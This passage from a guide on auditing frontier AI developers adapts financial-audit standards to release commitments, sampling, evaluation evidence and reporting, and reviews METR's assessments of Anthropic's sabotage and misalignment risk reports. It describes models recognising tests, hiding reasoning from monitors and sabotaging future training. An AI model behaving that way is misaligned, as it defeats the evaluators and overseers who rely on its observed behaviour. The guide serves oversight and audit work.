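The PCAOB points out that a missing approval does not always mean the accounts are wrong, because the payment may have been proper. Similarly, a release without a signature may have been safe. But the hypothetical developer claimed that an officer signed off on every release, so a missing signature makes that claim false even if the model was safe.

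For a claim about a test score, how close the score is to the danger threshold often matters more than the size of the error. Suppose a company's threshold is 20% on a biology test. If the company reported 19% and the auditor gets 21%, the two-point difference could change the decision to release the model. If it reported 5% and the auditor gets 12%, the seven-point difference leaves the model below the threshold, though the auditor should still find out why the results differ. The IAASB advises similar caution about results near a limit. In its example, the criteria allow a 10% error rate and the auditor finds 9%. The auditor may need to do more work even though the result is within the limit.

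It is harder to decide how much a model has to change before an earlier audit conclusion no longer holds. Brundage and colleagues report no consensus on this, even for changes in a model's capabilities, so the auditor has to rely on the changes named in advance. The auditor should also write down the rules on materiality before seeing any results, as the parties do with their definitions.

### Ratings instead of percentages

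The percentages in the invented case look more exact than they are, because the arithmetic is correct but the inputs are opinions. If the auditor had put control risk at 60% instead of 50%, the acceptable detection risk would have fallen from 10% to 8.3%, and the auditor would have needed a larger sample. Yet few people could explain how they know that deployment software would stop 50% of improper releases rather than 40%.

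A number can also become customary without anyone showing that it is right. Leslie observed in 1984 that the 5% audit risk in an American standard was apparently only an illustration but seemed to have become a standard itself. The invented case uses 5% because auditors are familiar with it, but nobody has shown that it suits a claim about preventing mass casualties.

The IAASB treats assessing risk as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement. Many auditors therefore use ratings such as low, medium and high. According to New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), international rules for financial audits now require auditors to assess inherent risk and control risk separately. Auditors place each inherent risk on a spectrum from lower to higher, based on how likely an error is and how large it could be. The EU's audit rules for the largest online platforms also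 call for an analysis of inherent, control and detection risk.

Ratings can also hide bad reasoning. A simple risk chart often gives the same "medium" rating to a very unlikely event with enormous consequences and a fairly likely event with modest ones. In a frontier AI audit, a plausible route to catastrophic harm should be enough for a high rating, even if the auditor thinks it improbable. Words like "high" also mean different things to different people, and a rating has little use unless it affects the work, so the team should agree on what each rating requires. For example, a high rating might mean that the auditor examines original records instead of relying on interviews.

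Percentages are still useful for the hypothetical developer's releases, because the auditor can count the releases and draw a sample. Percentages would add little to an assessment of whether a model might deceive its developer. The auditor would do better to give that risk a rating and explain it.

### Writing an entry that an outsider can follow

An entry that reads "Release process: high risk, test releases" is nearly useless because it doesn't identify which releases worried the auditor or why. The entry below, from the invented case, gives enough information for someone else to disagree with it.

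| Part of the entry | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Factor | Staff may not realise that a new tool or a higher computing limit counts as a material change |
| Source | The change history, which shows 130 such releases out of 240; interviews in which two release engineers said they thought only new weights needed testing |
| Affected claim | The developer released no materially changed model before the tests and the sign-off |
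| Inherent risk and reason | High: this is the most common type of release, and a new tool could give a model a dangerous ability that earlier tests did not cover |
| Control risk and reason | Maximum for now: the deployment software should block untested releases, but engineers can override it and the auditor has not yet tested it |
| Planned response | Test releases of this type as a separate group; compare the version tested with the version released; obtain the full list of overrides |
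| What would change the ratings | Inherent risk would fall if most of the changes proved too small to affect what the model can do; control risk would fall if tests showed that the software blocked untested releases |
| Prepared and reviewed by | Names and dates |

The auditor should record each risk factor with its source, the claim it affects and the planned response. The source lets a reviewer check the facts, and naming the affected claim helps the team leave out concerns unrelated to the audit. The planned response is easy to neglect, but PCAOB's *AS 1215* says auditors should link their responses to the risks they identified, so a reviewer should be able to start from any test and find the reason for it. The auditor should also record important factors that the team considered and rated low. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether the team dismissed a risk for good reasons or never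 thought of it.

*AS 1215* also provides a good test of the whole file, which must enable an experienced auditor "having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. The standard applies to audits under PCAOB rules, but a frontier AI auditor can easily adopt the same test. Before detailed testing begins, someone from another team could read the risk file and try to explain why the auditor plans to examine new tools before changes to safeguards. If they can't, the entry needs more work. The PCAOB expects its experienced auditor to have studied the company's industry, so this reader should know something about AI evaluation.

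The file should also show how the auditor's views changed. If, for example, the list of overrides showed that engineers had bypassed the deployment software 40 times in one month, the auditor would keep the original entry, add the new evidence and explain what extra work it led to. The PCAOB requires auditors to document such changes when they are significant, and to keep information that contradicts their final conclusions on significant issues. A team member who disagrees with the final conclusion on an important matter should record the disagreement.

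It is risky for auditors to wait until someone asks before writing these explanations down. Under the PCAOB's rules, an oral explanation alone does not prove that the auditor did the work. The amended *AS 1215*, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, gives auditors 14 days after releasing the report to assemble the final file. They must then keep it for seven years and may add to it but not delete anything. If a model causes serious harm three years after a favourable audit, investigators could use such a file to find out whether the auditor had considered that risk and why the planned tests had seemed sufficient.

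## Designing the tests and gathering evidence

Once the risk file is ready, the auditor has to turn each planned response into a practical test. For the invented developer, this means checking the tests and sign-offs for its 240 releases. The company has records of most of these, but the auditor has to decide which records to trust, how many to read, and how much the capability tests can prove.

### Seven techniques

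The PCAOB's *AS 1105* describes seven techniques for obtaining evidence in audits of company accounts, all of which can be adapted for use at a frontier developer.

| Technique | What the auditor does | Example at the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks people who should know | Asks release engineers which changes they thought needed testing |
| Observation | Watches staff do the work | Sits with the safety officer during the review of a release |
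| Inspection | Examines records or physical items | Reads the approval record and the original test output |
| Confirmation | Gets a written answer directly from someone else | Asks an outside testing group which version it tested, and when |
| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic | Works out a test score again from the individual marks |
| Reperformance | Independently repeats a procedure or control | Reruns a sample of the developer's evaluations |
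| Analytical procedures | Checks whether related figures fit together | Compares the number of releases with the computing time that staff used for evaluations |

Confirmation takes little effort and exposes few of the developer's secrets. The auditor should contact the outside testers directly, because part of a reply sent through the company could be removed before it reaches the auditor. If a confidentiality agreement limits what the testers can say, the auditor has to consider how much this weakens their answer.

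Analytical procedures can reveal a problem that isn't visible in any single record. Suppose a full set of capability tests takes six hours of computing. Testing all 240 releases would take 1,440 hours, so a total of 900 hours in the computing records would fall short by the equivalent of 90 releases. The company may have bought faster chips, in which case the auditor would want to see the invoice for them.

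Recalculation catches addition errors but not wrongly marked answers. Since a second AI model often does the marking, the auditor should also have a specialist re-mark some answers by hand. Before rerunning whole evaluations, the auditor should write down the settings, the number of attempts and how far a result must differ from the company's score to count as a discrepancy. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering evaluation plans in advance so that nobody can adjust the criteria to suit the results.

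### Checking that the tested model is the deployed model

One example test in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) is a cryptographic comparison of the evaluated and deployed models. For the invented developer, the auditor would compare the digital fingerprint in the test record with one from the live servers. The auditor should calculate the second fingerprint independently, because copying it from a company spreadsheet would only show that two company records agree. The comparison also has to cover the standing instructions, tools and safeguards.

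Companies can save computing by storing a model's weights less precisely, a process called quantization. The compressed file has a different fingerprint from the original, even if staff think of them as the same model, so the auditor should ask whether anyone tested the compressed version.

Identifying a model from outside is much harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained software to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their compressed versions. It was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Asking a model to identify itself usually produced the name of its model family but no reliable information about its size or compression. Log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each fragment of text, gave better evidence, but many companies do not provide them. Hardware that certifies which software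 is running could provide even stronger evidence, if the company installs it.

A later method did much better at distinguishing one commercial model from another. *KBF* (2026) describes using questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models tend to give different answers. The method detected all 155 substitutions in its main experiment and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. An auditor could adapt it by collecting answers from the tested version, then asking the public service the same questions at intervals during the year.

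A mismatch would not prove that the company had swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers choose their own standing instructions and randomness settings, often without documenting them, and these also change the answers. A dishonest provider can also take steps to defeat external tests. The auditor should therefore use questions as a spot check and base the conclusion on evidence from the servers.

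### Testing the design and the operation of a control

A control can fail because it was poorly designed or because people did not follow it, so PCAOB's *AS 2201* separates tests of design from tests of operation. To test the design, the auditor asks whether the control would prevent or detect serious failures if competent people with the necessary authority used it as intended. To test the operation, the auditor checks whether such people did use it that way.

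The auditor could run both tests on the invented developer's deployment software, which should block untested or unsigned releases. To test the design, the auditor could do a walkthrough, which means following one release from the first change to the live servers, using the same systems as the staff and asking them at each step what the rules require. The walkthrough might reveal that the software checks that a test record exists but not that it belongs to the version being released. This month's model would then pass the check with last month's record, even if everyone followed the procedure carefully.

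To test whether the software blocks releases that don't meet the requirements, the auditor could use a copy of the system to attempt one release without a signature and another with an old test record. This shows what the software does on that day. The auditor also needs the software's change history, because a test in December would not reveal that someone had switched off the block for three weeks in May. If the company installed the software only in October, the results would provide no evidence about the first nine months of the year.

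The auditor should test the safety officer's approvals throughout the year, because people are less consistent than software. The tests should cover holidays, when a deputy may sign, and the weeks before major launches. If the company's internal auditors tested some of these approvals during the year, the auditor may have less left to test.

Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or materially changed a decision. If an officer approved all 240 releases without asking a question, the releases may all have been good, so the auditor should check how long the officer had the results before signing. Signing off on a 300-page file after two minutes would suggest that the officer barely reviewed it.

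Showing that a control works usually takes more evidence than showing that it doesn't. If one engineer can override the block without anyone else's approval, the auditor needs few, if any, more examples to conclude that the design is weak.

### Which evidence is strongest

For tests of controls, the PCAOB ranks four techniques from least to most persuasive: inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance. At the invented developer, the weakest evidence would be the safety officer's assurance that every release gets a proper review. Watching one review would be better, although the officer might take more care with an auditor in the room. The approval records would be stronger still, because they would cover the whole year. The auditor would get the most persuasive evidence by trying to release an unsigned version.

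The PCAOB generally considers evidence more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, or if it is an original and not a copy. An approval record that the auditor exports from the system is therefore more reliable than the same record emailed by a manager. The auditor must also test whether company records are accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep them so.

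Interviews alone are not enough to conclude that a control works. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives several reasons why employees might hold back. They may fear retaliation, think that speaking up will change nothing, stand to gain financially from a release, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Admitting that the company knew about a danger could also help someone sue it for negligence.

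Employees can also be honest but wrong. The two release engineers who thought only new weights needed testing could sincerely say that staff had run every necessary test, even though dozens of releases with new tools had gone out untested. Interviewing ten more engineers with the same belief would not reveal the missed tests.

The auditor still needs interviews, because people know about shortcuts that nobody wrote down. Staff can mention these shortcuts more easily in private conversations and anonymous surveys. An admission that damages the company deserves more weight than a reassurance, but the auditor should look for records to support either. Obtaining existing messages early is sensible, because staff who know that outsiders are reading their messages may move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

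### Sampling the 240 releases

Some checks can cover every release. A short program could compare the fingerprints and times for all 240, and the PCAOB gives effective automation as one reason to examine every item. But a person has to read the original test output to see whether tests crashed and whether the officer received the full results. If that takes half a day per release, reading all 240 would take 120 working days.

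The auditor should draw the sample from the complete server logs rather than the list of approved releases, because that list omits any release that skipped approval.

Suppose 12 of the 240 releases, or 5%, broke the rule. To find the chance of catching at least one, the auditor first calculates the chance of missing all 12. The first release chosen has a 228 in 240 chance of being clean. If it is, the next has a 227 in 239 chance, and so on. For a sample of 52, multiplying all 52 fractions gives about 4.9%. Statisticians call this a hypergeometric calculation and write it more compactly:

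**chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(228, 52) ÷ C(240, 52) ≈ 95.1%**

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a sample of 41, the chance is about 90.0%.

These samples match the two detection risks in the audit risk model. The auditor tests 52 releases without relying on the deployment software, or 41 with some reliance on it. Testing 11 fewer releases may not justify the work of testing the software, unless the auditor needs to test it anyway.

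For a very large population, a simpler formula is accurate enough:

**chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

In this formula, p is the proportion of releases that broke the rule and n is the sample size. If p is 5%, the auditor needs to sample 59 releases for a 95% chance of finding at least one deviation. This is higher than 52 because the formula keeps p fixed, although each clean release the auditor removes raises the proportion of deviations among the rest. Even for a company with 24,000 releases, the auditor would need a sample of only about 59. In a similar PCAOB example, finding no deviations among 60 items supports a conclusion that the true rate is no more than 5%.

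#### What one deviation does to the result

One deviation in the sample changes the result considerably. The upper bound in the table is the largest number of deviations in the year at which the auditor would still draw a sample with this few deviations at least 5% of the time.

| Deviations in the sample of 52 | Best estimate for all 240 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 (4.6%) |
| 1 | About 5 (1.9%) | 19 (7.9%) |
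| 2 | About 9 (3.8%) | 25 (10.4%) |

If the sample contains one deviation, the auditor can no longer rule out 12 or more in the year. Reading another 28 releases and finding no more deviations would bring the upper bound back to 11, but only if the auditor had planned a sample of 80 from the start. Extending the sample only after a bad result gives the company a second chance, so an auditor who followed that rule would accept a year with 12 deviations about 7.7% of the time, not 5%. It is usually more useful to find out why the deviation happened and examine every release with the same cause.

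If the record for a selected release is missing and the auditor cannot test the release in any other way, PCAOB rules ordinarily require the auditor to count it as a deviation. Otherwise, a company could improve its results by losing the records of its worst releases.

The auditor also planned to test the 130 releases with new tools or more computing as a separate group. A random sample of 52 would include about 28 of them. If all 28 were clean, the auditor could rule out 12 or more deviations in the group, a rate of more than 9%. To rule out seven or more, a rate of about 5%, the auditor would need to read 45 releases from the group. The extra releases are worth reading because the auditor rated this group high risk.

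#### When sampling is the wrong method

Sampling suits sign-offs because there are many of them, they leave similar records, and a few late signatures may not matter much. Sampling is a poor way to look for one disastrous release. If only one of the 240 releases broke the rule, a sample of 52 would have a 22% chance of including it. The auditor would have to read 228 to have a 95% chance.

The PCAOB tells auditors to examine an item individually if they cannot justify the risk of leaving it out. For the invented developer, those items are all 12 new models and every release where an engineer overrode the software. The auditor must keep these results separate from the random sample, because deliberately chosen releases are not representative of the rest.

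Even reading all 240 files would not reveal a failure that they don't record. A release could have complete test output, a matching fingerprint and a timely signature, and still be dangerous because the evaluation was poor.

### Model evaluations as evidence

Evaluations are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model completes a dangerous task in a realistic test, it can do the task. If it fails, the model may lack the ability, or the evaluation may be flawed. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, quoted by NPR, considers evaluation results among the industry's best evidence on safety, so auditors can't ignore them. But they need to check the evaluation for several possible weaknesses before relying on a low score.

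#### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts. Small choices can change its score considerably. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested AI agents on 500 software problems. The open model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of them at its recommended setting for randomness but 20.4% with randomness set to zero. With different supporting software, it solved 34.4% on a single attempt and 52.9% with five attempts at each problem.

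These results come from coding problems and fairly weak models, and the gain from extra attempts was smaller for a stronger model. But they matter for dangerous capabilities because a criminal can also try five times. An evaluation of misuse should therefore report the chance of at least one success in several attempts, while the useful figure for a safeguard is the chance that it works on every attempt. DeepSWE-preview solved only 15.5% of the problems on all five attempts, and a filter that inconsistent would not stop an attacker who kept trying.

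The auditor can check elicitation by having specialists rerun some evaluations with better instructions, more attempts and the tools available in the released product. A much higher score would show that the company's elicitation was too weak. A similar score would be reassuring, but no check can rule out that someone else could get a higher score from the model.

#### Results that do not carry over to real use

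Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the test settings. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but tests can differ greatly from real use. A test might give a model one clear question and ten minutes, while a real user might spend a month on a project and ask colleagues for help.

Before release, the auditor can compare the test conditions with the planned product, including its tools, permissions and likely users, but no available check can confirm that a low score will hold in real use. After release, the auditor can compare the test results with incident reports and with misuse attempts that the company blocked. If the evaluation suggested that a model could not help with a type of attack and the logs contain cases where it did, the evaluation was wrong.

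#### Variation between runs

The same model can get different scores on the same test. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 combinations of model, supporting software and randomness setting ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied with randomness set to zero, because small differences in how computers process a model can change an early word and, with it, what the agent does next.

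Results on individual tasks can vary much more between runs than the overall score does. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall scores from five runs of one coding agent had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, but the agent passed 16 of the 32 scenarios in some runs and failed them in others. An auditor who reran a few scenarios once each could easily accuse an honest company of misreporting its results.

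Auditors can repeat a test to check whether a difference between scores is just noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) calculates that detecting a two-point improvement would take about nine runs and detecting a one-point improvement would take 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. If the company's result is 19% and the auditor's is 21%, on either side of a 20% danger threshold, one more run would do very little to show whether the model crosses it. Nine runs would be a sensible minimum, and a test with far fewer than 500 questions would probably need more.

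#### Models that recognise a test

Models, like people, may work differently when an auditor is watching. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. Mallen is less worried that models game their tasks for very long-term goals. He told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not.

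With employees, an auditor can use records from before the audit began. The closest equivalent for a model is its record of ordinary use, particularly inside the company. The auditor can compare that record with the test results, and a clear difference would be a warning that the model may behave differently when tested. The auditor can also search the model's written reasoning for signs that it detected a test. But no existing check can reliably show that a model behaved normally, because it might detect a test without this appearing in its written reasoning.

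#### Contaminated test sets

A test set is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this will often make the model look more capable than it is, so the company may restrict it unnecessarily. Contamination is more dangerous in a test of safeguards, because a model that has learned to refuse the requests in the test might still answer harmful requests it hasn't seen.

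If the scope gives access to the training data, the auditor can search it for the test questions. The auditor can also compare the model's score on the test with its score on new, private questions of similar difficulty. Brundage and colleagues also suggest adding canary data, distinctive material that would later help show whether someone had trained a model on the test. They want companies to promise not to keep auditors' questions or train on them without permission. These checks work best for exact copies and more easily miss paraphrased questions, so the private set is the better safeguard.

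### One complete line of an audit programme

The auditor can now write the full instructions for one risk at the invented developer.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | During the year, the developer released no new or materially changed model until staff had run the dangerous-capability tests on the release version and a safety officer had signed off |
| Risk | Staff may not realise that a new tool or a higher computing limit counts as a material change, and may release the model untested |
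| Test of design | Follow one such release from the first change to the live servers; in a copy of the deployment system, try to release one version without a signature and another with an old test record |
| Test of operation | Compare fingerprints and times for all 240 releases; read the full files for 52 chosen at random, enough others to bring the group with new tools or more computing to 45, all 12 new models, and every override |
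| Evidence | Server logs and live settings that the auditor exports directly; original test output; approval records; the software's change history and list of overrides |
| Threshold for the claim | No deviations. A new model released without its tests is material by itself. For any other deviation, find the cause, examine every release that shares it, and assess whether the deviations are material together |
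| Limit of a clean sample | If all 52 random files are clean, the auditor has 95% confidence that fewer than 12 of the 240 releases had a deviation that only a full reading would reveal |

The threshold is stricter than the sampling calculation because the developer promised to test every release, not 95% of them.

The auditor needs to check the quality of the capability tests separately. The auditor might choose the three evaluations with scores closest to their danger thresholds, have specialists improve the elicitation, and run each evaluation at least nine times. If the average score on any of them crossed its threshold, the auditor would have evidence that the company had underestimated the model's capabilities, even if all the required sign-offs were in place.

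## Reaching a conclusion and writing the report

After testing, the auditor must decide whether the evidence supports the company's claim and explain that conclusion to readers who will see very little of the evidence. ISAE 3000's rules for this carry over well to AI.

### Weighing the findings

The auditor first lists every deviation, including those that seem unimportant on their own, and gives the developer a chance to respond. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but not to influence the conclusions.

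The auditor has to make clear whether the conclusion is about the company's statement or its conduct. Suppose the developer announced that it had tested all 240 releases, and the auditor found one that it hadn't tested. The developer could change the announcement to 239 and disclose the exception. That would make the announcement accurate, but the company would still have broken its commitment to test every release. The Illinois audit is about compliance, so correcting the statement would not remove the deviation.

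ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to consider evidence both for and against the company's claim. The auditor can ask what records would exist if the claim were false, then look for them. At the invented developer, these might include a message complaining about a rushed test or a report of an incident involving an untested tool.

Follow-up questions can also change the evidence, as METR found while preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on its models' chain of thought. This mattered because a model that loses points for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its own report.

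#### Written statements from management

Near the end of the audit, the auditor asks managers to confirm in writing that they have provided all the relevant information they know of. At the invented developer, they would also confirm that the list of 240 releases is complete, that nobody altered the test records and that the auditor knows about every override. The people who sign should be in a position to know, since a chief executive who has never seen the deployment software, for example, can't usefully vouch for the overrides.

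Managers' signed statements support other evidence but can't replace it. If managers refuse to sign, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to discuss the refusal with them, reconsider their integrity and decide how the refusal affects the conclusion.

METR used a similar document, an assurance checklist, in its 2025 review. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, for example, that METR knew about any special tools needed to bring out the model's full abilities. It also asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers, and arranged to interview staff who had not yet seen them. It managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The method is worth copying, but with more interviews.

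### Choosing the form of the conclusion

Under ISAE 3000, an unqualified conclusion means that the company met the criteria in all material respects. A qualified conclusion means that it met them except for a stated problem, and an adverse conclusion means that it did not meet them. If there is too little evidence to decide, the auditor can issue a disclaimer, which is a formal refusal to conclude.

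A qualified conclusion is suitable only if the problem is not pervasive. A problem is pervasive if it is so widespread or fundamental that the words "except for" would mislead readers. The table applies this test to several possible results at the invented developer.

| Result | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No deviations | Unqualified | The evidence supports the claim |
| One capability test crashed before the release of a minor new tool, and nobody reran it | Unqualified, with the deviation described | The auditor found no other case, and a later test gave a very low score |
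| One new model went live two days before its capability tests | Qualified | The auditor had decided in advance that this would be material by itself |
| Four updates went live unsigned in the week of a major launch | Qualified | The deviations are material together but confined to one week |
| 78 of the 130 releases with new tools or more computing went out untested | Adverse | The failure affected about a third of all releases |
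| The company withheld the server logs for its 30 internal releases | Qualified | The auditor could check the other 210 |
| The company withheld all server logs and original test output | Disclaimer | The auditor could not check the central claim |

If the auditor finds no deviations in the sample, the report should state 95% confidence that fewer than 12 of the 240 releases had a problem visible only in the full file, such as a crashed test, because the unread files could still contain some. An auditor who considers even one crashed test material would have to read all 240 files before giving an unqualified conclusion.

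The crashed test needs more investigation than a single deviation might suggest, so the auditor searches the crash logs for all 240 releases and finds no other crashed tests. The random sample is then needed only as evidence about other kinds of deviation, and it contained none. If the logs were incomplete, the auditor could not rule out as many as 19 deviations in the year and would probably have to qualify the conclusion.

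The auditor could word the conclusion about the new model like this:

> Except for the release of one new model two days before its dangerous-capability tests, the developer complied in all material respects with its published release commitment from 1 January to 31 December.

#### When the company refuses access

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason. Under ISAE 3000, however, missing evidence leads to a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer, because an adverse conclusion requires evidence of a failure. The auditor can take account of both by issuing a disclaimer that describes what the company withheld, what reason it gave and why the auditor found that reason inadequate. The report should also include any material failure the auditor had already found.

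ISAE 3000 also lets the auditor withdraw if the law allows it. For a public audit, a disclaimer is usually better, because a quiet withdrawal would let the company look for another auditor without readers learning why the first one left.

A false claim also differs from one that the company has failed to support. Anthropic had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) that it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. This is a serious criticism but not an adverse conclusion about the risk itself, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion.

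### METR's reviews as early examples

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to worked examples of a frontier AI audit report. In each risk report, Anthropic argues that certain catastrophic risks from its models are low. METR reads a fuller version than the public gets and publishes its opinion of the argument.

The 2025 review, which Brundage and colleagues count as an early AAL-1 audit, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means actions by a misaligned model, such as poisoning the training data of future models, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described their work in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for possible future obligations, and published the report with an internal review and METR's review.

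Over about ten weeks, METR read the unredacted report, the draft internal review and samples of data from earlier alignment tests. It also drew on its own earlier measurements of the models. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitoring software, but decided that its test data did not closely match the behaviour the software was meant to catch.

METR graded each disagreement by its effect on the main conclusion, much as auditors judge materiality. An earlier draft contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version had 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR found no critical issues.

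Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about hidden intentions. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might pursue bad goals or recognise a test "instinctually", without writing any reasoning about it. METR still agreed that the sabotage risk was low, because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

A year later, METR worked from much less material when it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of that report, and METR called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during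 Anthropic's pre-publication review.

Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Both reviews disclose their access, their limits and the company's power over publication, but neither would qualify as an assurance report under ISAE 3000. The October reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's argument was convincing, but they could not check the underlying facts from the argument alone. The 2025 review drew on more evidence, but METR named no audit standard or level of assurance and had no measurable definition of "low". It called the sabotage risk "low" in one place and the risk from internal use of Opus 4 "very low" in another.

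The field's lack of methods explains much of this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) pointed out that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, added that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. The invented developer's auditor has an easier question to answer, because the tests either were or were not run before release. An auditor who also gives an opinion on catastrophic risk should keep it separate from the conclusion on compliance, since the evidence for that opinion will usually be much weaker.

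### What the report must contain

An ISAE 3000 report has a title that identifies it as an independent assurance report. The auditor names the intended readers, the subject, the criteria and the level of assurance, and explains what the company and the auditor were each responsible for. The auditor also identifies the standard, ethics rules and quality controls they followed, summarises the work, describes any significant limits on measuring the subject, states the conclusion, and dates and signs the report.

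An auditor working under the Illinois Act must also explain each deviation, assess the developer's internal controls in detail and make any recommendations for improvement. For the invented developer, the auditor could recommend that engineers need a second person's approval to override the deployment software. Such a recommendation would be useful even in a year without deviations, because a weak control may not have failed yet.

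The auditor must also state whether the developer has "substantially complied". An unqualified conclusion on all the duties would support a "yes", and an adverse conclusion on the whole audit would support a "no". A qualified conclusion is harder to classify. If the developer released one new model too early but met its other duties, auditors might disagree about whether it substantially complied, especially if the model was dangerous. The auditor should therefore explain the reasoning and not just use the statutory phrase. A disclaimer would leave the question unanswered, so a developer that withheld its records could pay for an audit that doesn't meet its legal duty.

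The Act requires publication within 30 days and permits redactions. That is a short time to settle every redaction, so the auditor and the company should start discussing them while the report is still in draft.

### Redactions

In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment on the redactions in its sabotage report. METR considered:

- what kinds of information Anthropic had removed
- whether its stated reasons were convincing
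- whether it had struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's
- whether the missing information was material to METR's disagreements

METR found the redactions small and reasonable. Only two sets of redacted details were material to its assessment: how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model, and how Opus 4 differed from 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described these details in general terms in the public version. METR saw the redacted computing estimates but could not directly verify them.

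The missing material mattered more in the August 2026 report. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Readers of only Anthropic's public version would probably have been too confident in the monitoring.

In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models covered posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A companion report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

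Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. That is a legitimate reason to keep technical details private, but it does not strengthen the remaining evidence. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objected that the report "is missing too much".

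METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Auditors should insist on the same right and also state whether each important redaction makes the company look better or worse. The invented developer's auditor might write, "The company removed the name of the tool involved in this deviation. The name does not affect the conclusion."

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version or a summary. Redaction can protect trade secrets, but the public version must not give a more favourable impression than the full one. If the hypothetical developer wanted to remove every mention of its untested new model, the auditor should refuse to include a conclusion in that version.

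### When findings expire

A company can change its models the day after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, called validity conditions, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds.

A change made after the audit affects some conclusions more than others. If the invented developer tested all its releases last year, a new model in January doesn't change that fact, but it gives readers less reason to assume that the company is still keeping its promise. A finding about what a model can do goes out of date more easily, because adding a tool may change what the product can do.

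| Event after the audit | Effect on the invented developer's report |
|---|---|
| Someone finds a release missing from the list of 240, or evidence of altered test records | The auditor reconsiders the conclusion for the year and withdraws it if necessary |
| The company removes the block in its deployment software | The conclusion for the year stands, but readers should stop relying on the assessment of that control |
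| The company rewrites its release commitment | The conclusion applies only to the old wording |
| The company changes a model's weights, tools, computing limit or safeguards | Any capability results in the report no longer apply to that product |
| Another year passes without an audit | The report is no longer good evidence of current practice |

METR has used several limits of this kind. Its review of the February 2026 research section applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so Anthropic could not use it to support claims about the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. In its March review of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) promised an updated review if Anthropic changed the public text in ways that materially affected METR's opinion. According to its full review (2026), METR agreed that the sabotage risk was very low but not negligible partly because there had been several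 weeks of use without major incidents. A major incident would therefore be a good reason to reopen the review.

An audit report should also state the date covered beside its conclusion, because many readers will assume that a report published in November describes the company in November. METR's reviews of the August 2026 report concerned Anthropic's models as of 15 July, but METR published them on 20 October and 5 November.

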